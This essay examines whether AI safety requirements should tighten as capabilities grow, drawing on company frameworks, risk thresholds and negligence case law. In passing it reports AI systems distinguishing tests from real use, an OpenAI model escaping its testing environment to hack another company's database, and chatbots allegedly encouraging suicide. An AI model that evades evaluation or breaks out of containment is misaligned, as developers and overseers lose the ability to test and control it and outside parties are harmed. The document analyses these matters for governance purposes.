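# Should the safety bar for AI systems rise automatically with their capabilities?

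## What would it mean for the safety bar to rise?

The safety bar for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what its developer must do or show before training, using or releasing the system counts as acceptable. Companies set part of the bar in their safety policies, and legislators and regulators set another part. Courts add to it when they decide, after something has gone wrong, whether a developer took enough care. AI systems keep gaining abilities, and safety methods change too, so a bar that suited one generation may not suit the next. People who want the bar to "rise" can mean quite different things, some much easier to defend than others.

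The debate centers on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software and operate a computer, while older AI systems mostly did one job each. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition that once referred to "today's" most advanced models and now omits that word, so the category moves with the technology. A model can therefore drop out of the frontier because newer models have overtaken it, without becoming any less dangerous.

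Most company policies concentrate on a short list of severe harms: help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and dangers from models that act on their own or speed up AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. There is no agreed threshold for a severe harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured,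 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is more than a hundred times the dollar figure in the two laws.

### Capability, safeguards and residual risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is a source of risk, from the risk itself. A model's hacking skill can hurt people only if someone wants to misuse it, gets access to the model and finds a vulnerable target. Safeguards lower the chance or the size of the harm. They include filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who gets access, security against theft of the model, and training the model to refuse harmful requests.

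Safety engineers call the risk before safeguards "inherent risk" and the risk after them "residual risk." Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company assesses the inherent risk, mitigates it, assesses the residual risk, and then decides whether to accept it. That decision is always necessary because safeguards always leave some risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that in other safety-critical fields, a named "risk owner" has to accept the residual risk or do more to reduce it.

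Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a success does. Greater capability can push up any of the three. So can the way a developer releases a model. If anyone can download the model itself, users can copy it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the harm may exceed what the same model would cause behind a public online service.

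### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

An acceptable-risk threshold, or risk threshold, is the highest residual risk at which a developer may go ahead. It combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Koessler and colleagues set out the idea for frontier AI using examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

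A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a company might require tighter security and monitoring once a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. This threshold doesn't include the probability of an attack or the number of victims.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the more principled tool, but advise companies not to rely on them alone. Estimating the risk from a frontier model is extremely hard because there is little data from past incidents and the worst outcomes are rare. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about likely attackers and society's weak points. And a developer that has to stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. Testing what a model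 can do is easier, though not easy. So they recommend using risk thresholds to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. This means first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then tracing the steps that lead from a capability to deaths or damage, and finding the capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit.

Companies have largely adopted capability thresholds as triggers for safeguards without stating how much risk they will accept. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most common type and defends them as a workable compromise. Bengio and colleagues (2026) found that company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically had no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,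 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that capability thresholds capture whether harm is possible but often neglect how likely it is, which depends on things outside the model, such as who the attackers are. A capability threshold may therefore be too strict where few attackers could use the capability and too lenient where many could.

Anterola and colleagues tried in July 2026 to convert company thresholds into expected harm. For cyberattacks, they could start from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but they had to use their own illustrative values for attack volumes and success rates. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. Companies will therefore likely keep relying on capability thresholds for a while. This means that when a company adds safeguards because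 a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders can see the safeguards but cannot tell whether the residual risk has fallen, stayed level or grown.

### Four ways for the bar to rise

Suppose a model attracts 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year. With its safeguards in place, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Suppose also that this is exactly the acceptable limit.

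| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| More capable model, old safeguards | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $100 million |
| More capable model, added safeguards | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| Same model, lower limit | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $2 million |
| Tenfold use, old safeguards | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
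| Tenfold use, same total | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |

Now the developer builds a more capable successor. With the old safeguards, one attempt in 100 would succeed, so the developer has to make the safeguards ten times as effective to get back to $10 million. In this sense the bar rises, because keeping residual risk the same takes stronger safeguards. Anyone who accepts a fixed limit has already accepted this, and can only dispute whether the successor is more dangerous.

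Lowering the limit is a separate proposal and needs its own justification. If society decides to tolerate only $2 million of expected harm a year, the success rate has to fall to 1 in 5,000 even though the model has not changed. One possible justification is that better safeguards have become available, so a risk people once accepted for lack of an alternative is now unnecessary.

Use can also grow while the model and the limit stay the same. If ten times as many people use the original model and misuse grows in proportion, the expected harm rises to $100 million a year. Whether this raises the bar depends on whether the limit applies to each use or to the yearly total. The old safeguards still meet a limit per use, but to keep the yearly total at $10 million, the developer must cut the risk per attempt to a tenth of what it was. Aviation's limit is per flight-hour, so ten times as much flying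 at the permitted rate would mean ten times as many expected disasters. A yearly limit for each model would prevent this growth for a single product, but the total across all products would still grow with the number of models on the market.

A threshold based only on capability does not respond to growth in use, because the model's capabilities stay the same. This gap matters because, by Bengio and colleagues' count, at least 700 million people were already using AI every week when their report came out. The tenfold figure, however, depends on misuse growing in proportion to use, and it may not, because determined attackers may have been among the earliest customers. Wider use also brings wider benefits, which may be a reason to let the total rise somewhat.

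Finally, the bar can rise if developers must provide stronger evidence, even when every number in the table stays the same. Suppose a developer claims the 1-in-1,000 success rate because 300 test attacks all failed. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attacks would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to about 5 percent when n is roughly 3/p. So 300 failed attacks rule out only rates above about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 percent confidence, and the expected harm could still be close to $100 million. Supporting the original claim takes about 3,000 attacks without a success, and supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, so a lower limit usually requires more evidence.

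Even that calculation is too favorable to the developer, because it assumes that test attacks resemble real ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Stronger evidence can therefore also mean outside testers, or a safety case (a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting). It can also mean a safety margin, which requires the estimated risk to be some distance below the limit to allow for error. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin and that company frameworks often omit it.

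### What "automatically" can mean

A bar can rise automatically because somebody fixed a trigger in advance. Company policies contain many such "if-then" commitments, which require certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic's safety levels work this way, and some laws attach duties to the amount of computing power used in training. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called its *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the framework, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development. The response is not fully automatic, because somebody has to decide that the model has crossed the threshold and that the risks have been "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI's leadership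 can approve or reject what its internal safety group recommends.

Another option is to tie the bar to an outside standard that changes over time. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. When the best existing system improves, the requirement tightens without being rewritten. The EU code works similarly by calling for "state of the art" methods of risk modeling, but it does not define them, as Jackson and colleagues complain.

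The safety bar can also fall when it is set against a moving reference point. Many AI companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, and they often compare it with other AI models. If those models are growing more dangerous, each new model seems to add little risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually normalize risks that people would have called intolerable at the outset.

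The bar can also move through a general duty applied case by case. Since 1974, British health and safety law has required employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. When a safeguard becomes cheap enough, the duty requires it without any amendment to the law. Koessler and colleagues say the principle encourages continuous risk reduction, but they also report the complaint that it is vague and can stifle innovation.

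Under discretionary revision, unlike all of these, the requirement changes only when the people in charge choose to rewrite it. METR, an AI evaluation group, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and all twelve contain provisions for updates. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a revision that September with explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it added a new class of "Tracked Capability Levels". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Those revisions responded to growing capability, but companies can also use their discretion to loosen the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company "may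 adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, the general duty that matters most here comes from negligence law. Someone who sues a developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused their injury, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. To decide causation, courts normally start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the breach, which may be hard to answer when a criminal used the model alongside other tools. The safety bar is part of breach, which depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, meaning the care that a prudent person would have taken in the circumstances. A more dangerous model changes the circumstances, and so does a new safeguard that costs little.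 Courts can take both into account without changing the rule, for instance by weighing the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent, a test that lawyers call the Hand calculus.

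## Does the law already ask for more care as danger and knowledge grow?

In negligence law, reasonable care depends on how much harm an activity could do and on what the person doing it knows. Judges worked out both points in ordinary accident cases, most of them British, involving a garage, a cricket ground and a group of knitting factories. The British decisions do not bind American courts, where most of the big AI developers would face lawsuits, but American negligence law is similar on both points.

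### Care in proportion to danger

In May 1947 Edward Paris, a garage hand for a London borough council, was knocking a bolt off a vehicle with a steel hammer when a chip of metal flew into his right eye. He was already blind in his left eye, so he lost his sight completely. Employers did not usually provide goggles for this work, and one witness had not seen a mechanic wear them in 37 years of visiting repair shops. The Court of Appeal reasoned that Paris's blind eye made an accident worse but no more likely, and that only the likelihood mattered. The House of Lords rejected that reasoning in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), and a majority found the council negligent. Lord Simonds dissented but agreed that the seriousness of the injury matters.

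Suppose attacks using a more capable model are no more likely to succeed than before, but a successful one would do ten times the damage. The developer is then in the same position as the council in *Paris*, and under that case the greater potential damage is enough to call for more care.

The care the law requires also depends on how likely the harm is. In *Bolton v Stone*, a cricket ball cleared a club's fence, which stood 17 feet above the pitch, and hit Miss Stone outside her home, almost 100 yards from the batsman. A neighbor recalled balls reaching his house or yard only five or six times in 30 years. The House of Lords found for the club in 1951, although anyone could have foreseen that a ball would come over sooner or later.

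A danger's rarity alone does not justify ignoring it, though *Bolton*, read alone, might suggest that it can. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, established this in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* in 1966. A ship had leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because nobody closed a valve, and sparks from welding set the oil alight. A fire was unlikely, but it could do great damage and preventing it would have cost nothing. Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it.

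Many of the worst dangers from frontier models fit this description because they are improbable in any one year but very serious. A developer that leaves out a cheap and effective filter would therefore gain little by arguing that an attack was unlikely. The cases are much less useful when the only effective precaution is expensive, such as keeping the model off the market.

California's legislature has adopted the same idea for AI. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding in the state's SB 53 that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The finding explains why the legislature acted but does not itself give an injured person a right to sue.

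### Superior knowledge and skill

Under section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, courts take above-average skill or knowledge into account when deciding whether someone acted as a reasonably careful person would. Courts do not lower the standard for beginners. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of driving, where the law judges a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver by the same standard. Section 12 qualifies this example, because the professional's extra skill can count against them if they fail to use it.

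The English version comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), in which a widow sued after her husband died of a cancer caused by oil at work. The factory's doctor knew about the danger. The judge, Swanwick, held that an employer may normally follow an established practice unless it is clearly bad, but must keep reasonably up to date as knowledge develops. An employer who knows more than average about the risks may have to take more than the standard precautions. In a 1984 case, another judge, Mustill, cautioned that courts should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow", that is, for failing to move ahead of everyone else.

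It is not obvious how to apply both ideas to a company that has begun to doubt the usual practice but has not yet changed it. The UK Supreme Court considered that problem in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

### The knitting factories

Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire clothing factory in 1971. For the next 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and it slightly damaged her hearing. A government code of practice published in 1972 set the limit at 90 decibels, which is roughly three times as much sound energy because the decibel scale is logarithmic. The code included a warning that keeping to the limit would not remove all risk, because some people's ears are more easily damaged.

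By 1976, new international and British standards let employers go beyond that general warning and estimate how many workers would lose hearing at noise levels below 90 decibels. In 1982 the European Commission proposed a limit of 85, but withdrew it two years later after industry objected. A milder directive followed in 1986, requiring employers to make ear protectors available above 85 and to have them worn above 90. The British government consulted on it in 1987, and the resulting regulations took effect on January 1, 1990.

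The courts had to decide when, before those regulations, a reasonable employer should have been protecting workers between 85 and 90 decibels. They gave these dates for liability in negligence:

| Judges | Average employers | Better-informed employers |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, 2007 | January 1990 | January 1985 |
| Court of Appeal, 2009 | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Supreme Court majority, 2011 | January 1990 | January 1985 |
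| Supreme Court dissent, 2011 | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

The majority thought the code was clear official guidance that a prudent average employer could rely on until the 1987 consultation. They then allowed employers two years to put protection in place. Lord Dyson said that following a code is not always a defense. The defense may fail if heavy lobbying has weakened the code, if everyone in the industry has been apathetic about the danger, or if the code has fallen behind the science.

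The better-informed employers were Pretty Polly and a subsidiary of Courtaulds, a large textile group. Courtaulds had opposed the 1982 proposal because of its cost, but had not argued that noise between 85 and 90 decibels was harmless. In the first half of 1983, its legal department and medical officer recommended ear protectors for workers exposed to noise in that range. A Pretty Polly memorandum from December 1982 put the risk of hearing damage after 40 years at zero for 80 decibels, 10 percent for 85 and 21 percent for 90. The trial judge concluded that by the start of 1983 both companies knew enough that they had to act, and gave them two years to do so. Neither company had to pay in these test cases because none of their employees in the cases had proved hearing loss from the work, but the date could affect other claims.

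Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, disagreed with his colleagues in the majority about these two companies. Their figures came from publicly available material, and he thought they had learned nothing new and had only decided, earlier than others, that something should probably be done. In his view, making them liable would punish them for starting to move ahead of the industry but not getting far enough. Lord Dyson and Lord Saville kept the trial judge's date. Lord Dyson thought it was enough that the companies had recognized that the code's limit was no longer acceptable.

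Lord Kerr dissented, and Lord Clarke agreed with him. Lord Kerr argued that employers who relied on the code also had to heed its warning about workers with sensitive ears, and that from 1976 they could estimate how many would suffer. In his view, it did not matter that their advisers had recommended 90 decibels, because the employers had asked how to comply with the code when they should have asked how to avoid foreseeable harm. He added that ear protection was affordable, which is hard to answer because the trial judge had found that cost was never a good reason for not offering it.

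The decision gives employers an incentive to stay ignorant of risks. Guy Warwick, a small company also involved in the case, was treated as an average employer although there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code. The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive for companies with safety departments to be worse off than those who "wallow in relative ignorance".

### What AI developers know

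Frontier developers look much more like Courtaulds than like Guy Warwick, because they test their models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's February 2025 report that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026 the company reported that one of its models had reached that point. OpenAI would now struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

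Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, make a similar point about companies' public warnings of misuse. They also expect states to differ. Some courts have refused to hold gun makers liable for foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability was socially undesirable or hard to administer. Those courts might treat AI developers the same way.

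The argument from superior knowledge is stronger against a frontier developer than it was against Courtaulds. Lord Mance objected that Courtaulds had no relevant facts of its own, but he accepted that greater liability is appropriate when a company's extra resources or diligence produce new knowledge. AI developers have plenty of private information because they can study models before release, see how customers use them and withhold the results of failed safety tests.

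Choi suggests that courts might expect someone who builds AI models to have skill equivalent to a doctorate in machine learning, but not to use cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice. At a frontier company, however, much of the relevant safety work is cutting-edge research, and the company's own staff may have done it. A developer that has found a safeguard and shown that it works could hardly excuse leaving it out because the rest of the industry didn't know about it. It would have a better excuse if the safeguard had worked only in a small experiment.

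A duty that grows with knowledge can also discourage people from finding things out. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits will make developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks, which society currently relies on them to discover. The law partly addresses this, because under *Stokes* an employer is judged by what it ought to know as well as what it does know. A developer that skipped a test its competitors routinely ran could still be negligent. But if nobody has run the test, an injured person would have to show both that a reasonable developer would have run it and what it would have found. This is one reason Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to check that companies are looking for dangers before anyone gets hurt.

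### The case for negligence and the first chatbot lawsuits

Legal scholars had mostly assumed that negligence was a poor fit for AI. Many preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, or product liability, which depends on whether a product was defective. Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it is general and flexible, like the models themselves. The same model can write software, give advice and carry out tasks on its own. It can also hurt people without being sold, for example if a thief steals it, or if the developer releases it for free or uses it carelessly inside the company.

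Ramakrishnan describes one such case from 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar accident, in which a computer worm escapes during a test and damages millions of machines. Product liability may not cover an accident like this, because the developer has not sold or distributed the model. Negligence law can, because the developer owes reasonable care to people its testing foreseeably puts at risk.

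Ramakrishnan also argues that courts applying negligence can consider a model's benefits to people who neither make nor buy it. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused but could not charge for all these benefits, it might withhold useful abilities even when releasing them would do more good than harm.

Negligence law also has gaps, some serious. It usually gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent may have no claim against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Injured people may also find it expensive to prove exactly what a developer did wrong. For clear malfunctions, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let a jury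 infer carelessness from the model's behavior alone. Neither proposal is established law.

The chatbot lawsuits might have tested some of this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide after he used the company's chatbots. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025. By January 2026, however, the company and Google had agreed to settle it along with four related cases, so no jury will decide what reasonable care required in *Garcia*.

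The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide. Seven more complaints against OpenAI followed in California on a single day that November. Ramakrishnan, whose account includes events up to late July 2026, still treats the claims in *Raine* as allegations. California has meanwhile barred defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

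These cases are a limited guide to how courts would treat a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. They concern a chatbot's conversations with its users, whereas in an attack a criminal would use the system to harm others. They do show how slowly courts may resolve questions about AI and negligence, since most viable claims settle before judgment.

### Could safer machines raise the standard for people?

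The law professor Ryan Abbott has proposed a different way for technology to raise the standard of care. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he argued that if a supplier can show that an autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine's accidents under negligence instead of strict liability. This would encourage people to switch to the safer technology. Once machines are safer than people, he would also judge people against the machines. A driver who hit a pedestrian could then be liable because a computer would have stopped in time, even if no human could have.

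One objection is that judging human drivers against a computer effectively abandons the reasonable care standard. Negligence law already holds clumsy people to a standard they may not meet, but most people can meet it. If no human could react as fast as the computer, careful driving would no longer protect anyone from liability. Abbott's supporters can answer that the mistake was to drive at all when a safer machine was available. That answer is more convincing for a taxi company choosing between human drivers and automated cars than for someone who cannot afford a new car.

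Choi's approach also conflicts with that of Abbott, who would assess what the machine did much as a court assesses a person. Choi thinks courts should examine the people who design, test and maintain AI systems, because focusing on the technology lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. Ramakrishnan likewise sees serious difficulties in holding developers liable for a model's "torts" as employers are for their employees'. A court could reject Abbott's way of judging machines and still accept that reasonable care sometimes includes using a safer machine.

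### Why more care need not mean less risk

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a more capable model with the old safeguards would raise expected harm from $10 million a year to $100 million. The cases on danger and knowledge give the developer strong reasons to do more, but they do not require it to bring expected harm back to $10 million, let alone down to $2 million. If affordable safeguards cut the figure to $30 million and going further were extremely expensive, a court might find that the developer had taken reasonable care, even though the public would still face three times the original risk. If a cheap safeguard could bring expected harm below $10 million, *Wagon Mound* would be a good reason to require it.

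In the knitting factories, the risk that employers could lawfully leave in place eventually fell, even though the noise was no more harmful in 1990 than in 1972. Lord Clarke observed that the science had scarcely changed since 1970 either, but that industry and regulators had changed their view of how much risk they could disregard. Mustill had allowed for this in 1984, when he wrote that changes in social awareness, as well as better knowledge and technology, can turn a tolerated risk into one that employers must guard against.

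For average employers, the majority in *Baker* waited for officials to signal that change. The dissenters would have acted more than a decade earlier, because employers could have known about the harm and prevented it at modest cost. A court judging a frontier developer would have less official guidance to wait for. The 1972 code at least gave employers a numerical limit, which AI companies' safety policies typically lack.

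## Is it enough for a developer to do what its rivals do?

When there is no official limit, courts often look at custom, meaning what most members of an industry actually do. A developer sued over a missing safeguard could argue that its rivals did not use it either. The best-known American answer to this argument comes from a 1932 case about two tugboats.

### The tugs without working radios

On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads in Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale hit them near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow leaked, and its pumps failed. The tugs rescued the crews before both barges sank on March 10.

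A government station in Arlington, Virginia, broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. On March 8 the morning forecast predicted increasing winds, and the evening forecast predicted winds becoming "fresh to strong". Four other tugs with similar tows took shelter at the breakwater that day, and three of their captains testified that they had received radio forecasts. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had their own radios on board, one of them homemade, but neither worked properly. No statute required tugs of this kind to carry a receiver.

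In *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), the federal appeals court in New York held the tugs' owner liable for not providing working radios. The barges' owner shared the liability, because sound barges should have survived a March gale. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but he insisted that courts must have the last word, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions are so important that a company cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everybody else does too. Radios were easy to require because they cost little and were fairly reliable, and a tug with half a mile of heavy barges behind it could do little once a storm arrived.

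### Had most tugs already got radios?

Hand could have decided the case without his most famous sentences. He thought there was "no custom at all", because some tugs had receivers and others did not. Some owners had thought the device necessary, and he was content to say that they were right and the others "too slack".

The trial judge had reached the same result for a different reason. Coxe (1931), in *The T.J. Hooper*, relied on a tug captain's testimony that 90 percent of the tugs working along the coast had radios, and found that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice". Hand saw no general custom among owners, because many of the radios belonged to the captains and only one towing company supplied them itself. If Coxe was right, the owner of the *Hooper* had fallen behind the rest of the industry, and the case is weak evidence that courts will condemn an industry as a whole.

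*The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (Epstein 1992) is a history and theory of custom in accident law. Its author, the legal scholar Richard Epstein, is the leading defender of custom, according to *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson 2008). He argues that people who deal with each other voluntarily and repeatedly have good reason to consider each other's interests, so their customs tend to be efficient. A court knows less about the business and has less to lose from a mistake. Barge owners hired tugs by contract, so towing fits this theory well. On Coxe's view of the facts, a judge who followed Epstein could have held the tugs' owner liable without claiming the power to overrule an industry.

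Epstein's argument applies less well to frontier developers than to tug owners. A bank that buys access to a model can bargain over its safeguards or choose another supplier, but someone harmed by a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital's computers had no say in that bargain. The customs of AI companies and their customers may not reflect that person's interests at all.

### Why doctors could set their own standard

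For most of the twentieth century, American courts made an exception for doctors. A doctor who followed the profession's customary practice had met the legal standard, and a jury could not decide that the practice itself was careless. Peters's *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* gives two reasons for this. Judges doubted that jurors could evaluate medical methods, and they trusted doctors to put patients ahead of profit. Arizona's Supreme Court used the second reason in 1985 to explain why doctors could set their own standard and automotive engineers could not.

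*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a rare case of a court overruling a medical custom. An ophthalmologist had failed to give a younger patient a simple test for glaucoma, which can cause blindness. Undisputed expert evidence indicated that professional standards did not require the test for patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them have the disease. The Washington Supreme Court held the ophthalmologist liable anyway. Gibson thinks the profession had weighed the costs and benefits sensibly and the court had not. He also cites a later study suggesting that the experts were wrong about their profession's practice, and that many ophthalmologists were already testing younger patients.

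In both *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling*, the precaution may already have been common when the court required it. Courts can require more than an industry's usual practice, but these two cases suggest that they more often act against those who have fallen behind it. An AI developer is probably at greater legal risk if it lacks a safeguard that several rivals have than if it lacks one that nobody has tried.

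The exception for doctors has been shrinking. By 2000, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected custom as the test, and nine more had endorsed a test of what a reasonable physician would do. Peters, who advised the drafters of a new *Restatement* on medical malpractice and strongly supports their proposal, estimates that nearly half the states have now abandoned custom as a matter of law. Under the draft, the test would instead be whether other doctors regard the care as competent.

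Peters has good evidence that custom can lag far behind research. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Doctors at university hospitals have told him that it was legally safer to keep using discredited methods like everyone else than to stop. A rule that protects custom can therefore penalize people who improve on it.

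### Should AI developers get the same treatment?

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, considers whether people who build AI models should count as professionals. He would give that status to an occupation only if its work depends on judgment because the field is an inexact art, those judgments carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and the occupation serves a vital function in society. If AI work qualified, a jury could ask only whether a developer had departed from customary practice. This rule would allow a range of methods above a minimum level of competence, which suits a field where experts disagree or knowledge changes quickly.

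Choi had earlier argued that ordinary software developers meet all three conditions. He is less sure about AI. Its builders use judgment, mostly before training, when they choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the data. But in 2024 he did not think society depended on AI as it does on other software, and he expected modern AI methods to make agreement among experts easier. For now he prefers strict liability, so he does not currently support judging AI developers by what their rivals do. Later, he would use that customary standard for questions on which experts still disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where they agree on a baseline.

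The condition about society's dependence is easier to meet now that hundreds of millions of people use AI every week, although not every use is vital. A customary standard also requires an established industry practice, which is the greater difficulty. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) places AI in a "pre-standard phase", with no agreed measures of performance and no mature insurers or certifiers. Standards bodies have published frameworks for managing AI risk, but courts have adopted few of them. When the medical profession is divided, some states let a doctor rely on the practice of a "respectable minority", but in AI that minority might be a single company.

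The small number of frontier developers also makes deferring to custom riskier. No single ophthalmologist can change what ophthalmologists customarily do, but if only five companies are at the frontier, each accounts for a fifth of the custom, and a company that drops a safeguard helps to lower the standard by which a court would judge it. The old reason for trusting doctors is hard to extend to companies racing to release products, which look more like Arizona's automotive engineers.

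### What following a standard proves in court

Hurwitz and Lu conclude that meeting a written industry standard is almost never conclusive in court, and that failing to meet one is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for combinations of terms such as "industry standard" and "liability", and found 107 cases that discussed standards in substance, in fields ranging from electricity supply to bicycle helmets.

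In most of these cases, the standard was one piece of evidence among several. In 2022, a federal court in Georgia let jurors consider international safety standards but would not tell them that violating one was automatically a breach. A company's internal rules can also be evidence of what due care required, so an AI developer's published safety policy could help an injured person's case. California's Supreme Court held in 2018 that a manufacturer may sometimes use industry custom to show what a safer design would have involved or cost, but not to argue that following custom frees it from liability. Pennsylvania's courts are stricter and, in design-defect cases, do not let a manufacturer tell the jury that its product complied with industry standards.

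The closest case to AI so far involved Tesla's driver-assistance system. The judge let Tesla use an engineering standard that sorts automated driving into levels to show that a driver must supervise its system at all times. In August 2025, the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

The date of a safety standard can also matter. The Mississippi Supreme Court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 did not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But a federal appeals court let an injured person use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. AI developers publish new safety methods every few months, so lawyers are likely to argue about what was known and possible when a particular model came out.

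Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their survey is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical analysis. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey chapter from their case summaries and outline, and Hurwitz revised it. The sample is also probably biased, because a claim that looked hopeless once the company proved compliance may never have produced a published decision. Even so, the survey's central finding agrees with the long-settled doctrine that obeying a safety statute does not rule out negligence. The main exception is when a legislature says otherwise. Congress has blocked certain state-law claims over medical devices that went through federal premarket approval, and it could do the same for AI.

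### What AI companies customarily promise

The best evidence of what AI developers customarily do comes from the safety frameworks they publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A score of 0 percent means a framework does not mention a practice, and 100 percent means it meets the highest standard.

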